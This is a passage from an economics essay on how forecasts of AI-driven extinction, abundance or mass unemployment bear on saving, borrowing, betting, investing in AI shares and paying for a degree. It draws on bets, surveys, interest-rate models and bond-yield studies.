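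In Luxembourg the relationship ran the other way. Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi surveyed workers there for *Threats of AI?* and found that those who saw more risk from AI and other advanced technology paid more into voluntary pension plans. The effect came mainly from people in less stable jobs. The researchers used instrumental variables to try to establish whether the perceived risk caused the extra saving. This method relies on differences in perceived risk that have no other connection with saving, and it is hard to verify that such differences exist.

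The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The American study asked workers about their plans and counted as saving only the income they intended neither to spend nor to invest. The Luxembourg study looked at pension contributions. A worried worker who moved money from a savings account into a pension could appear to save less in the first study and more in the second. Both surveys asked about jobs, so they do not show how many people have stopped saving because they expect extinction or abundance, as Soares has done and Musk recommends.

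## Borrowing and betting on the end of the world

If money will soon be useless, a person could stop saving and also borrow as much as anyone will lend them to spend now. Extinction would cancel the debt, and abundance would make it trivial to repay. Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, thinks sincere pessimists would do this. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he writes that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He sees this as a sign that they don't take their own view seriously.

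### What a loan costs if the world goes on

Zvi Mowshowitz advises people who fear AI against heavy debt, except for a mortgage. He asks what a borrower will do if the loan comes due in 2033 and the world hasn't ended. A borrower who plans to repay has to start preparing now, which leaves little extra to spend, and one who doesn't prepare will be in real trouble if the world lasts longer than they expected.

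Repayment costs the borrower nothing in the extinction and post-scarcity outcomes and the full amount in the unequal and ordinary outcomes, which have a combined illustrative probability of 60%. Suppose a person borrows $10,000 at 4% above inflation and repays it in one sum after 30 years. They will owe about $32,400 in today's money, so the expected cost is 60% of that, or about $19,500. If a dollar is worth as much to them later as now, the loan breaks even at an interest rate of 1.7% above inflation. Some mortgages have had rates that low, but credit cards and personal loans charge more.

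The unequal outcome may make borrowing even less attractive, because the borrower would still owe the debt after losing their wages. If repaying a dollar hurts three times as much in that outcome as in the ordinary one, the weight on repayment rises from 0.6 to 1.0, and the chance of a singularity is no longer a reason to borrow.

A much more pessimistic person has a better case for borrowing. If Nate Soares's forecast is taken as an even chance of surviving the next ten years, a ten-year loan breaks even at about 7.2% above inflation, so a personal loan at 7% offers almost no gain. A loan at 3% is well worth taking, but falling marginal utility still limits how much to borrow. Someone who earns the same in both decades and has no savings should borrow about 20 months' income with a gamma of 1, ten months' with a gamma of 2 and seven months' with a gamma of 3. Many people with no opinion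 about AI have larger mortgages. Caplan is right that pessimists have a reason to borrow, but an even chance of doom within a decade doesn't justify borrowing on the scale he has in mind.

Mowshowitz reaches a similar view about an even more pessimistic forecast. He describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone, as believing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could come very soon, seems inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapses, and will almost certainly be fatal. Even someone who believed this would face a large chance of having to repay the money while they were still alive, perhaps just before it could have made a difference. Credit is also limited, and a person who uses it up now will not have it later, when they may know more.

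He would change his advice for someone who is very confident that events will be fast and drastic and who also has a good use for the money, such as improving the outcome for everybody, where spending has less effect as time passes. He makes an exception for mortgages because of their low rates, long terms and favourable tax treatment, but warns that a house ties up capital and ties its owner to one place.

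### Bets in which the doubter pays first

An ordinary bet on the end of the world is pointless for the pessimist, who could never collect. Caplan avoids this by having the optimist pay the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can spend the money, and repays a larger sum if the world survives.

Suppose the doubter pays $1 and the believer promises to repay $*k*, adjusted for inflation, after *T* years. If *r* is the interest rate above inflation, a certain payment of $*k* at that date is worth *k*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ today. The believer, who puts the chance of survival at *p*, expects to pay only a fraction *p* of that. They gain if *p* × *k*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ is less than 1, which means

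*p* < (1 + *r*)ᵀ / *k*

The doubter expects to gain if their own estimate of *p* is above the same threshold, so both parties can expect to gain if the threshold lies between their estimates.

Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in January of that year. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if a human deliberately destroys the world with an AI under their control.

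Here *k* is 2 and *T* is 13. With interest at 2% above inflation, the threshold is 1.02¹³/2, or about 65%. Yudkowsky therefore gained in expectation if he thought in 2017 that the world had less than a 65% chance of lasting until 2030, or a risk of at least 3.3% a year. At an interest rate of zero, the threshold would be 50%.

The formula assumes that the believer spends the $100 and pays the $200 later from other income. To be sure of having the $200 in 2030, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside $155 at 2% interest in 2017, which is more than he received. Mowshowitz's objection to borrowing therefore also applies to the bet, which benefits a pessimist only to the extent that they don't set money aside in case they lose.

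The economist Scott Sumner commented on the announcement to ask how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to pay a mortgage after the world ends either. The bet hardly differs from a loan, apart from the publicity. Doubling money in 13 years means earning 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would stay below that figure. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate is better off doing so, however soon they expect the end. Refusing such a bet is therefore poor evidence that a pessimist is insincere.

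Accepting the bet isn't strong evidence of sincerity either. Yudkowsky explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. This gave him the joking idea of exploiting Caplan's winning streak by betting him that the world would end. He said the bet didn't necessarily express a strong view about the odds. Another commenter thought the outcome depended most on whether both men or their estates would remember to settle in 2030. If Caplan thinks he might not be paid even if the world survives, he should multiply the chance of survival by the chance of payment before comparing the result with the 65%.

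Caplan made a second bet in 2026, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid Colburn $250, and Colburn promised to pay back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world does not end by 1 January 2030. That is a return of at least 19% a year above inflation. At 2% interest, Colburn should expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of survival is below about 54%, which implies a risk of 14% a year or more. These terms would make no sense as an ordinary loan if cheaper credit were available, so Colburn's acceptance shows more conviction than Yudkowsky's did, though $500 is still a small stake.

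A commenter under the 2017 announcement reported a bet with much longer odds. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of both happening below 1%. The bet concerns only what happens after such a machine exists, so Yudkowsky could be nearly certain that it would end the world and still have no idea when it will be built.

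### The followers of Harold Camping

In May 2011 a sharper test of belief was possible, because one group expected the end on a particular day. Harold Camping, president of the American Christian broadcaster Family Radio, taught that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May and leave everyone else to suffer until he destroyed the world on 21 October. Like the irrelevance argument, the prophecy allowed only two fates in which money would be equally useless.

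In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum four weeks later, after the predicted date. They recruited people leaving his Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco on 14 May. Adventists also expect Christ to return, but their church holds that nobody can know the date.

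Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then tossed a coin to decide whether the choice counted. If it did, they drew a ball. A participant who had circled the amount on that ball received a cheque for it, payable in four weeks. Anyone else received a $5 cheque payable immediately. The smallest circled amount affected which cheque a participant received but not the size of the later one, so nobody could gain by misstating their minimum.

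The researchers surveyed 27 people from the Bible study and 29 Adventists. They excluded four people from the Bible study: a mother and daughter who had discussed their answers, and two visitors who were not followers. The median Adventist wanted at least $7 to wait four weeks, and the average was about $20. Of the 23 remaining Camping followers, 22 turned down every amount below $500, and one asked for $200.

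To convert these answers into beliefs, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that both groups were equally impatient. The median Adventist valued a dollar in four weeks at 5/7 of a dollar today. If *p* is the chance of the world continuing as usual, a follower who is indifferent between $5 now and $500 later has 5 = 5/7 × *p* × 500, so *p* is 1.4%. The median follower was therefore at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. An equally impatient person who gave the prophecy an even chance would have accepted $14 later instead of $5 now.

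The researchers also varied the expected cost of a wrong belief by giving some participants' choices a 50% chance of counting for real money and others' only 6%. Camping's followers held out just as firmly at the higher chance. This suggests that small incentives did not weaken their certainty, although a sample of 23 could easily have missed a moderate difference. Ethics rules kept the researchers from offering thousands of dollars, and about half of those approached declined after reading the consent form. Some refused because the task resembled gambling or Sunday work, so the strictest believers may well be missing from the sample.

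The Adventists' ordinary answers make it unlikely that Camping's followers misunderstood the task or distrusted the cheques. The followers believed the prediction enough to give up money in private, where they could not impress anyone. Several also told the researchers that they were running down bank accounts or winding up businesses. But they were nearly certain about a date less than two weeks away. Interest hardly matters over four weeks, so belief dominates the choice. Over 13 years, interest and impatience can outweigh even a large chance of doom. A pessimist who gives humanity an even chance of surviving the decade would behave much more like the Adventists than like Camping's followers if offered money payable next month.

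When 21 May passed, members of an online forum for believers began proposing new dates. Two hours after the predicted time, its moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing for midnight in Jerusalem. After that midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions continued until Camping announced on 23 May that a spiritual judgment had taken place. Mowshowitz's warning about admitting a wrong forecast applies to these believers, and an AI pessimist with unpayable debts might also be tempted to keep moving the date.

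### Why either extreme should raise interest rates

Someone who wants to borrow because they expect the world to end soon can take advantage of lenders who disagree. If everyone expects the same thing, there are no such lenders. People who doubt they will need money later want to borrow rather than lend, so the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to put off spending. The rate also rises if everyone expects to be much richer, because an extra dollar will then add less to their wellbeing than it does today.

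Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. With a term for the end of the world, it reads

*r* = time preference + yearly hazard + gamma × consumption growth

Here *r* is the real interest rate, and time preference is the rate at which people discount later benefits simply because they come later. The hazard includes only extinction and post-scarcity, because money still matters in the unequal outcome. With the illustrative probabilities, the two have a combined chance of 40% over 30 years, or about 1.7% a year. The table sets time preference at 1% and gamma at 1.

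| What everyone expects | Yearly hazard | Consumption growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary future | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| The illustrative probabilities | 1.7% | 1% | 3.7% |
| An even chance of surviving ten years | 6.7% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Explosive growth, starting now | 0% | 30% | 31% |

With a gamma of 2, the last rate would be 61%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this reasoning to infer what markets expected of AI. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They preferred interest rates to share prices as a guide because growth may raise a company's profits, while extinction would make its shares worthless.

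Their longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), tests whether interest rates follow growth. The three economists combined yields on inflation-linked bonds with professional economists' forecasts for 89 countries. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the method, and by 0.53 points on average. If that average held far outside the range of the data, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 points to interest rates. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

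For extinction risk, Chow and colleagues rely on indirect evidence that people who expect to live longer save more. In Malawi, savings rose where a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives. Extinction risk could have a larger effect than this evidence suggests, because a person who expects to die young may still save for their children, but someone who expects everyone to die has no such reason. The effect could also be smaller if people respond to an illness they can see but not to an argument about AI. The studies of nuclear fear and saving are also relevant here.

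### Where the link can fail

The Ramsey rule depends on marginal utility, which growth need not reduce. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues themselves discuss two ways growth could leave a later dollar as valuable as before. New goods that people badly want might keep appearing, or people might care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In either case, explosive growth would not raise interest rates, though a risk of extinction still would.

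Uncertainty can even lower interest rates, because people who fear that AI may leave them poorer save as a precaution. In the standard version of the model, rates fall by half of gamma squared times the variance of growth. With a gamma of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this lowers the rate by 2 percentage points. Unequal gains can have a similar effect. In Caleb Maresca's model, rates fall even as growth accelerates (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

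The extinction part of the argument also works only if people who fear extinction save less or borrow more. Mowshowitz's reasons for not borrowing weaken this part. If most people who fear extinction keep saving for the futures in which money still matters, their fears will barely affect interest rates. Professional investors who share the fear could bet on higher rates instead, but they would have to wait for other investors to agree.

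### What happened to bond yields when new models came out

If investors take transformative AI seriously, bond yields should move on news of its progress. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US Treasury bonds around 15 release dates for major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points from three weeks before a release to three weeks after. Under the simple argument, yields should have risen if the models were impressive.

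The updated version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by how the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved around each release. It moved closer for 17 and further away for 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that seemed to bring good news about progress.

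To check whether this was chance, they measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a fall as large as the one around the 17 releases occurring by chance was 0.7% over three weeks on each side and 4% over six weeks. For all 30 releases, the figures were 3.9% and 13.2%, so the longer-lasting fall is less certain when the good and bad news are combined. More than half the releases came in 2025, and many of the six-week windows overlap, which makes it hard to separate one model's effect from the next.

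In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome has become less likely. The model treats doom and bliss alike because a dollar is worth nothing after either. With a gamma of 2, the average release would correspond to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Thirty such falls would lower that chance by almost 3 points, which is more than the entire real interest rate in the ordinary row of the table. This literal reading is hard to believe unless investors changed their minds back between releases.

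Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence that changing odds of doom or bliss can't be the whole explanation. Long-dated ordinary bonds gained proportionally more value than inflation-protected bonds due on the same date, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation. If only the odds of doom or bliss had changed, both kinds of bond would have gained in the same proportion. Yields could also fall while investors expected faster growth if AI's profits went to rich households that save much of what they earn, or if faster progress improved the government's finances and made its bonds safer. The releases seem to have moved the bond market, but we can't tell from the direction alone what investors now expect.

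### What long-term rates can and cannot reveal

In March 2026, Basil Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The absence of very high rates is mainly evidence that investors are not certain of explosive growth. Suppose real rates will stay at 2% unless explosive growth raises them to 31% in 20 years. If investors were sure of that growth, a 30-year bond would have to yield about 10.9% a year. If they gave it an even chance, the bond would yield only 4.1%, and at a 10% chance only 2.3%. Bond buyers pay for the futures in which they will want the money, so the chance of a future in which they will hardly want it has little effect on the price.

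A difference of 0.3 points is hard to distinguish from the effects of government deficits, ageing populations and worries about inflation. Small changes in the assumptions matter just as much. Suppose the 30-year real yield is 2.5%, gamma is 1 and ordinary growth is 1%. If time preference is 1%, the hazard could be 0.5% a year, which means a 14% chance of extinction or post-scarcity over the life of the bond. If time preference is zero, the hazard could be 1.5% a year and the chance 36%. The same yield is therefore consistent with investors who are sceptical of both outcomes and with investors who consider them almost as likely as the illustrative probabilities assume.

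A pessimist who thinks the market is wrong can try to profit by borrowing for a long time at a fixed rate. If they owe a single payment in 30 years at 2% and rates jump to 5%, the present value of the debt falls by 58%, so they can cover it by setting aside much less than they borrowed. Mowshowitz agrees that such a loan would be good for someone who expects events to become very strange soon, but he doesn't think counting on investors to notice in time is a good plan. The borrower may have only months to spend the gain if investors notice because extinction is near, and will hardly need it if they notice because abundance is near.

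## Building up capital in case wages disappear

In the unequal outcome, savings could matter more than they do today. Fear of this outcome has produced a slogan in Silicon Valley that people have only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass", those who own nothing when their labour loses its value and can never earn their way up.

### How wages could shrink while ownership survives

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why accumulating capital currently raises wages. Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as tools, factories and computers, and at present it needs people to work it. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As owners accumulate more capital, each unit earns less, while workers become relatively scarce and earn more. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners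 to people who own the oases in a desert. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to the people who use the water. In rich countries, capital's share of national income has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

Machines that can do everything a worker does would break this pattern. Employers wouldn't need to pay a person more than the cost of running a machine that does the same job, so that cost would cap wages. Each extra machine would also stay useful, because it wouldn't need a person to operate it. Owners could therefore reinvest their income in more machines without lowering their returns, and their share of all income would approach 100%. This would require no change in the law. People who own shares and land would keep them and the income they produce, while someone who owns nothing by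 then could hardly earn enough to buy any.

But wages can shrink as a share of income without falling. If the economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share dropped from 60% to 1%, total pay would still rise by two thirds. Trammell and Patel accept in a note that absolute wages may be very high, and that labour's share could rise if people remain necessary for some important goods. For the unequal outcome to occur, capable machines must also be so cheap that a wage equal to their running cost won't support a person, or their owners must bid up the price of land, energy and other things that people need.

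Many people would enter such a world with very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Of the publicly traded shares that American households own, the richest tenth hold 93% and the poorest half hold 1%. Poorer people who have wealth often hold much of it in a house, which saves them rent but doesn't help produce machines or energy. Some of the fastest-growing companies may also be closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

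Trammell and Patel expect wealth gaps to keep widening, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. If one fortune grows at 12% a year and another at 10%, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of about 2.5 over fifty years. They advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future economy to accumulate capital early and take unusual risks, though they admit that such a person will probably go bust. This advice is for people who care about their rank, and someone who mainly fears poverty should avoid these risks because they usually lead to it.

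### How much a saved dollar would have to be worth

Suppose a saved dollar adds 1 unit of wellbeing in the ordinary outcome, *k* units in the unequal outcome and nothing in the other two. With the illustrative probabilities, its expected value is

0.4 + 0.2*k*

In the two-period model of retirement saving, this sum replaces the chance that savings count. Without a possible singularity, the sum would be 1. With one, it equals 1 when *k* is 3, as noted earlier, so a possible singularity is a reason to save more only if *k* is above 3.

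The value of *k* depends on how much the dollar buys and how badly its owner needs it. Let *R* be what a saved dollar buys in the unequal outcome, relative to what it buys in the ordinary one. Then

*k* = *R* × (consumption in the ordinary outcome / consumption in the unequal outcome)^gamma

The table applies this to people who would live on $40,000 a year in the ordinary outcome. All amounts are in today's prices.

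| What happens in the unequal outcome | Yearly consumption | *k* if gamma = 1 | *k* if gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings provided half the person's income, and the other half stops | $20,000 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, but savings buy ten times as much | $200,000 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Savings provided 5% of income, the rest stops, and savings buy ten times as much | $20,000 | 20 | 40 |
| The same, with a public payment of $60,000 a year | $80,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
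| The same, with a public payment of $380,000 a year | $400,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

High returns and cheap goods don't necessarily make *k* large, because they also make the saver richer. For someone with substantial savings and a gamma of 2, a tenfold increase in what those savings buy cuts *k* from 4 to 0.4. *k* is highest for people with a little capital and no other income. The first few thousand dollars of savings therefore matter far more than the next hundred thousand, but the people with the best reason to save more are often the least able to afford it.

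Public payments reduce *k* because they support people who own nothing. Expropriation can lower or raise *k*. If the state might seize everything, *k* falls in proportion to the chance that it does. But if the state takes half of everyone's savings and gives nothing back, a person who lives entirely on savings is poorer and needs each remaining dollar more. In that case, *k* stays the same if gamma is 1 and doubles if gamma is 2.

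### A race for relative wealth

If many people draw the same conclusion, they may end up competing with one another. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models such a race. This is a different model from the one mentioned earlier, in which interest rates fall. Here all households start with the same wealth and the same beliefs, and none of them knows when transformative AI will arrive. When it does, machines replace all human labour, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays fixed, but it now consists of AI labour, which households receive in proportion to

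(household wealth / average wealth)^lambda

If lambda is 0, every household receives the same amount of AI labour, as if nobody had lost a job. If lambda is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another receives 10% more AI labour. If lambda is higher than 1, the richer household receives more than 10% extra.

Capital therefore gives its owner both the usual return and a claim on future labour income. A bond gives no such claim, so people will lend only if the interest compensates them for forgoing it. Maresca calculated the resulting interest rates under two sets of beliefs about when the technology will arrive, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus.

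| Interest rate in the first year of the model | No competition (lambda = 0) | Proportional shares (lambda = 1) | Strong advantage for the rich (lambda = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year loan, Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.87% |
| One-year loan, Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 18.51% |
| 30-year loan, Cotra | 7.21% | 12.22% | 13.29% |
| 30-year loan, Metaculus | 5.66% | 12.47% | 15.44% |

The race is wasteful because wealth brings an advantage only when others have less. If lambda is 1 and one household has 10% more wealth than the rest, it gets 10% more AI labour. If every household adds 10%, each gets the same share as before but has consumed less to get there. No household can safely stop on its own, because its share would shrink. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all worse off.

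The numbers are not a forecast, since households in the model begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca himself calls extreme. The race for shares of AI labour is also purely wasteful in the model because he fixes the total amount in advance. If extra saving paid for data centres and robots, there would be more AI labour to share, and households would get back part of what they gave up. The investment might also bring transformative AI closer, which would be good if that AI leads to post-scarcity and terrible if it leads to extinction. Maresca leaves to future research a version of the model in which people can build more AI labour.

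He also points out that most households, unlike forecasters, probably expect the economy to continue much as it is. This changes what the model implies for an individual saver. If few other people are racing to save, someone who saves more does gain relative wealth, and at a lower cost than if everybody were racing.

### Would the losers be rich anyway?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that well-off people worry far too much about building up capital before wages disappear. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls futures ruled by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and post-scarcity. He argues that people would be fine even in those futures, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. In Alexander's worst case, a person would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

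After readers objected to the part about the moon, Alexander restated his argument more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If AI doesn't transform the economy, labour won't become obsolete. If it does, and the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market will become $2.5 million. People who own nothing could stay as well off as they are today if charity and government together redistributed 1% of wealth. He notes that charity in the United States already redistributes about 2% of income, and government about 25%. Growing a six-digit fortune to eight digits before the singularity would therefore bring little more than pride.

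The threshold depends heavily on how small the shoreline is. If the unequal outcome has a probability of 10% instead of 20%, and post-scarcity or extinction takes up the rest, *k* must exceed 6 before a possible singularity is a reason to save more. At 2%, it must exceed 30. Alexander gives no calculation to show that the shoreline is "tiny", and the mechanism that Trammell and Patel describe requires no unusual event beyond full automation. But the table of *k* supports his second point, since generous public payments can bring *k* well below 3 even for people with almost no savings.

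The $2.5 million figure depends on an ordinary portfolio growing as fast as the economy. If most of the growth went to companies that small investors can't buy, and the portfolio grew only tenfold, the saver would have $250,000. Withdrawing 4% a year would then provide $10,000 instead of $100,000. A few thousand dollars more would make a great difference to someone with that income.

A calculation in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) supports Alexander by showing that even very inefficient redistribution could leave households better off if the economy grows enough. In the calculation, the economy grows tenfold, but households that don't own private AI capital lose so much of their share that their consumption halves. If the government then takes 30% of the owners' consumption and wastes 27% of the proceeds, these households end up with 3.5 times what they had before the growth. Andrew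 Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper. He notes that one of its propositions is wrong as stated, although this calculation doesn't depend on it.

We can't tell from the calculation whether governments would be generous. Governments now have a reason to look after people, because healthy and educated workers pay taxes and keep the economy running. That reason would weaken if machines did the work. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier in one respect, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work. But owners of capital could move new investment to countries with lower taxes, and could do so faster when returns are high. People in countries without large AI companies would also depend on foreigners' generosity, since most public redistribution stops at the border.

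Alexander agrees that savings are useful for the transition, when people may lose their jobs long before the economy has grown a hundredfold. Growing that much would take about 18 years even at 30% a year. Suppose a person without wages spends $30,000 at the end of each year. If their investments return 30% a year above inflation, $100,000 will support them indefinitely. If returns are 5% for the first five years and 30% after that, they need about $208,000. If returns stay at 5%, they need $600,000.

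### Would property rights survive?

Another objection is that a singularity would void existing property rights. Property lasts only while someone enforces it, and a superintelligence would be stronger than any state. If it didn't care about people, it would have no reason to respect their property. If several such systems traded with one another, they might enforce their own contracts but not protect humans in the same way. Even a benevolent superintelligence might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

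This argument is persuasive for machines that act on values of their own, whether good or bad. It is less persuasive if developers build very capable systems that follow their instructions and obey the law. Governments, courts and company boards would then still decide who owns what, and most of the people who run them have property to protect. Events might also move too quickly for anyone to agree on a different system of ownership.

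Doubt about whether ownership will survive should lower the probability of the unequal outcome but not *k*, because that outcome is by definition one in which earlier ownership still matters. A person who thinks there is an even chance that AI would abolish property in what would otherwise be the unequal outcome should halve its probability from 20% to 10%, which raises the threshold for *k* from 3 to 6.

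Owners could also lose out even if the law protects them. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a post on LessWrong, compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without violence. Factories and railways replaced farmland as the most profitable capital. Much of the growth went to new firms that the old owners did not own, and nobody could predict the gains well enough to capture them all. The post argues that the same could happen to people who enter the singularity owning everything. Even today, no fund lets an investor buy a share of every start-up.

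One commenter replied that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that people notice the families who kept their money and forget those who lost it. The nobility's history is better evidence about power than about comfort, because a class can lose control of a country while many of its members still live well. If humanity's share of wealth fell to 1% while total wealth grew a thousandfold, people would still own ten times as much as now, provided they could keep it. A saver who wants security has less to fear from this history than one who wants influence, but still has reason to diversify widely and not rely on land or today's largest companies.

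### AI shares as a hedge

A person who fears losing their wages to AI could buy shares in the companies that would profit. The shares would pay most when the person most needed the money. They are only a partial hedge, because ordinary investors can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't yet exist.

Hedging with AI shares may also be expensive. In Chen's model, a singularity cuts household consumption by 25%, even though the whole economy grows by half. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, investors pay $26.50 for each dollar of yearly dividends from AI companies and $13.30 for each dollar from other companies. So $100 buys a yearly income of $3.77 from AI shares or $7.52 from other shares. The singularity multiplies AI dividends by 3.2 and other dividends by 1.2, which raises these incomes to $12.08 and $9.02. Buyers of AI shares therefore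 give up half the income before a singularity to get about a third more after one. If a singularity has a 20% chance of causing extinction, the price of a dollar of AI dividends falls to $20.50, because the shares pay nothing after extinction.

Real AI companies may be a worse hedge than those in the model. Trammell and Patel say that most profits from new technologies have gone to the owners of things that complement them, as when railways enriched the people who shipped goods by rail. AI shares could also fall sharply, and according to *AI stocks could crash*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, other shares would most likely fall at the same time. In a crash, someone who works for an AI company could lose both their job and their savings.

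Another post on that forum, *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, found that donors who want more money for AI safety if AI advances quickly would usually do better with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Workers who could lose their wages have a stronger reason to hedge than donors do, but most shouldn't borrow to invest, because they would have to repay the loan even if the shares fell. Alexander points out that people who don't work for an AI company can still buy shares in Google, or in Microsoft and Amazon for an indirect stake in OpenAI and Anthropic. He advises against putting most of one's money into these shares.

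Zvi Mowshowitz objects on other grounds, advising people who worry about AI not to invest in any AI company that could be short of funds, because the money speeds up the development they fear. In 2023 he made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which had so much cash that their share price hardly affected what they could spend. That exception no longer holds for a company that has to issue shares to pay for its data centres.

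The strength of the objection also depends on whether a person buys existing shares or new ones. Money paid for existing shares on a stock exchange goes to the seller, and the company benefits only if the purchase raises the price at which it can later issue shares or reward staff. For a small investor, this effect is tiny. Money paid for new shares in a start-up goes to the company. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore strongest against investing in young private companies, which are also the ones Trammell and Patel expect to grow fastest.

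## Paying for education and leaving money to children

A degree is also an investment, but most of its financial return comes through wages. In the unequal outcome, a degree may not raise its owner's income, even if capital is worth more than ever. The return therefore depends almost entirely on the ordinary world lasting, and it takes several decades to arrive.

### What a degree is worth if the ordinary world may end

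Suppose a degree costs $160,000 in fees and lost wages and raises a graduate's earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a discount rate (the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less) of 3%, the extra earnings are worth about $462,000 today, nearly three times the cost.

A quick way to allow for a singularity is to add the yearly hazard to the discount rate, so a 5% hazard raises a 3% discount rate to 8%. The exact way is to multiply each year's earnings by the chance that the ordinary world still exists that year, then discount at 3%.

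| Yearly hazard | Value of the extra earnings, quick method | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $462,000 | $462,000 |
| 3% | $301,000 | $294,000 |
| 5% | $238,000 | $228,000 |
| 10% | $153,000 | $138,000 |

The degree stops paying for itself when the annual hazard reaches 8.3% by the exact method, or 9.4% by the quick one. At an annual hazard of 3%, the earnings are worth over 1.8 times the cost.

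These figures overstate the degree's value in one respect, because graduates usually gain less early in their careers than later. If the degree added $10,000 a year for 20 years and then $30,000 a year for another 20, the total would be the same, but at a 5% hazard the exact value would be only about $152,000, which is less than the cost.

Real costs and returns vary widely. According to College Board figures in *It's time for students to start committing to colleges* (Torres, 2026), private nonprofit colleges in the United States charge an average of $45,000 a year in tuition and fees, or $180,000 over four years, not counting lost wages. People with four-year degrees earn about 60% more than those who stopped at high school, so the typical gain over a wage of about $33,000 is $20,000. Part of that gap probably reflects differences between people who go to college and those who don't, so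 a degree adds less than the averages suggest.

### Starting a degree or finishing one

A forecast that justifies not starting a degree can still be a bad reason to abandon one partway through. Suppose the student pays $40,000 at the start of each of four years and gets the wage gain only after graduating. The exact break-even hazard depends on how much of the degree remains.

| Years left | Remaining cost | Break-even hazard |
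|---|---|---|
| 4 | $160,000 | 6% |
| 2 | $80,000 | 13.5% |
| 1 | $40,000 | 25% |

In 2025, a computer science and mathematics student cited an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within six years, based on Metaculus forecasts (bell-boy, 2025, *thoughts on the eve of agi*). If AGI ended the ordinary world as soon as it appeared, the chance of that happening would be about 11% each year. Judged by earnings alone, someone with this forecast shouldn't start a four-year degree, but should finish one that is half done.

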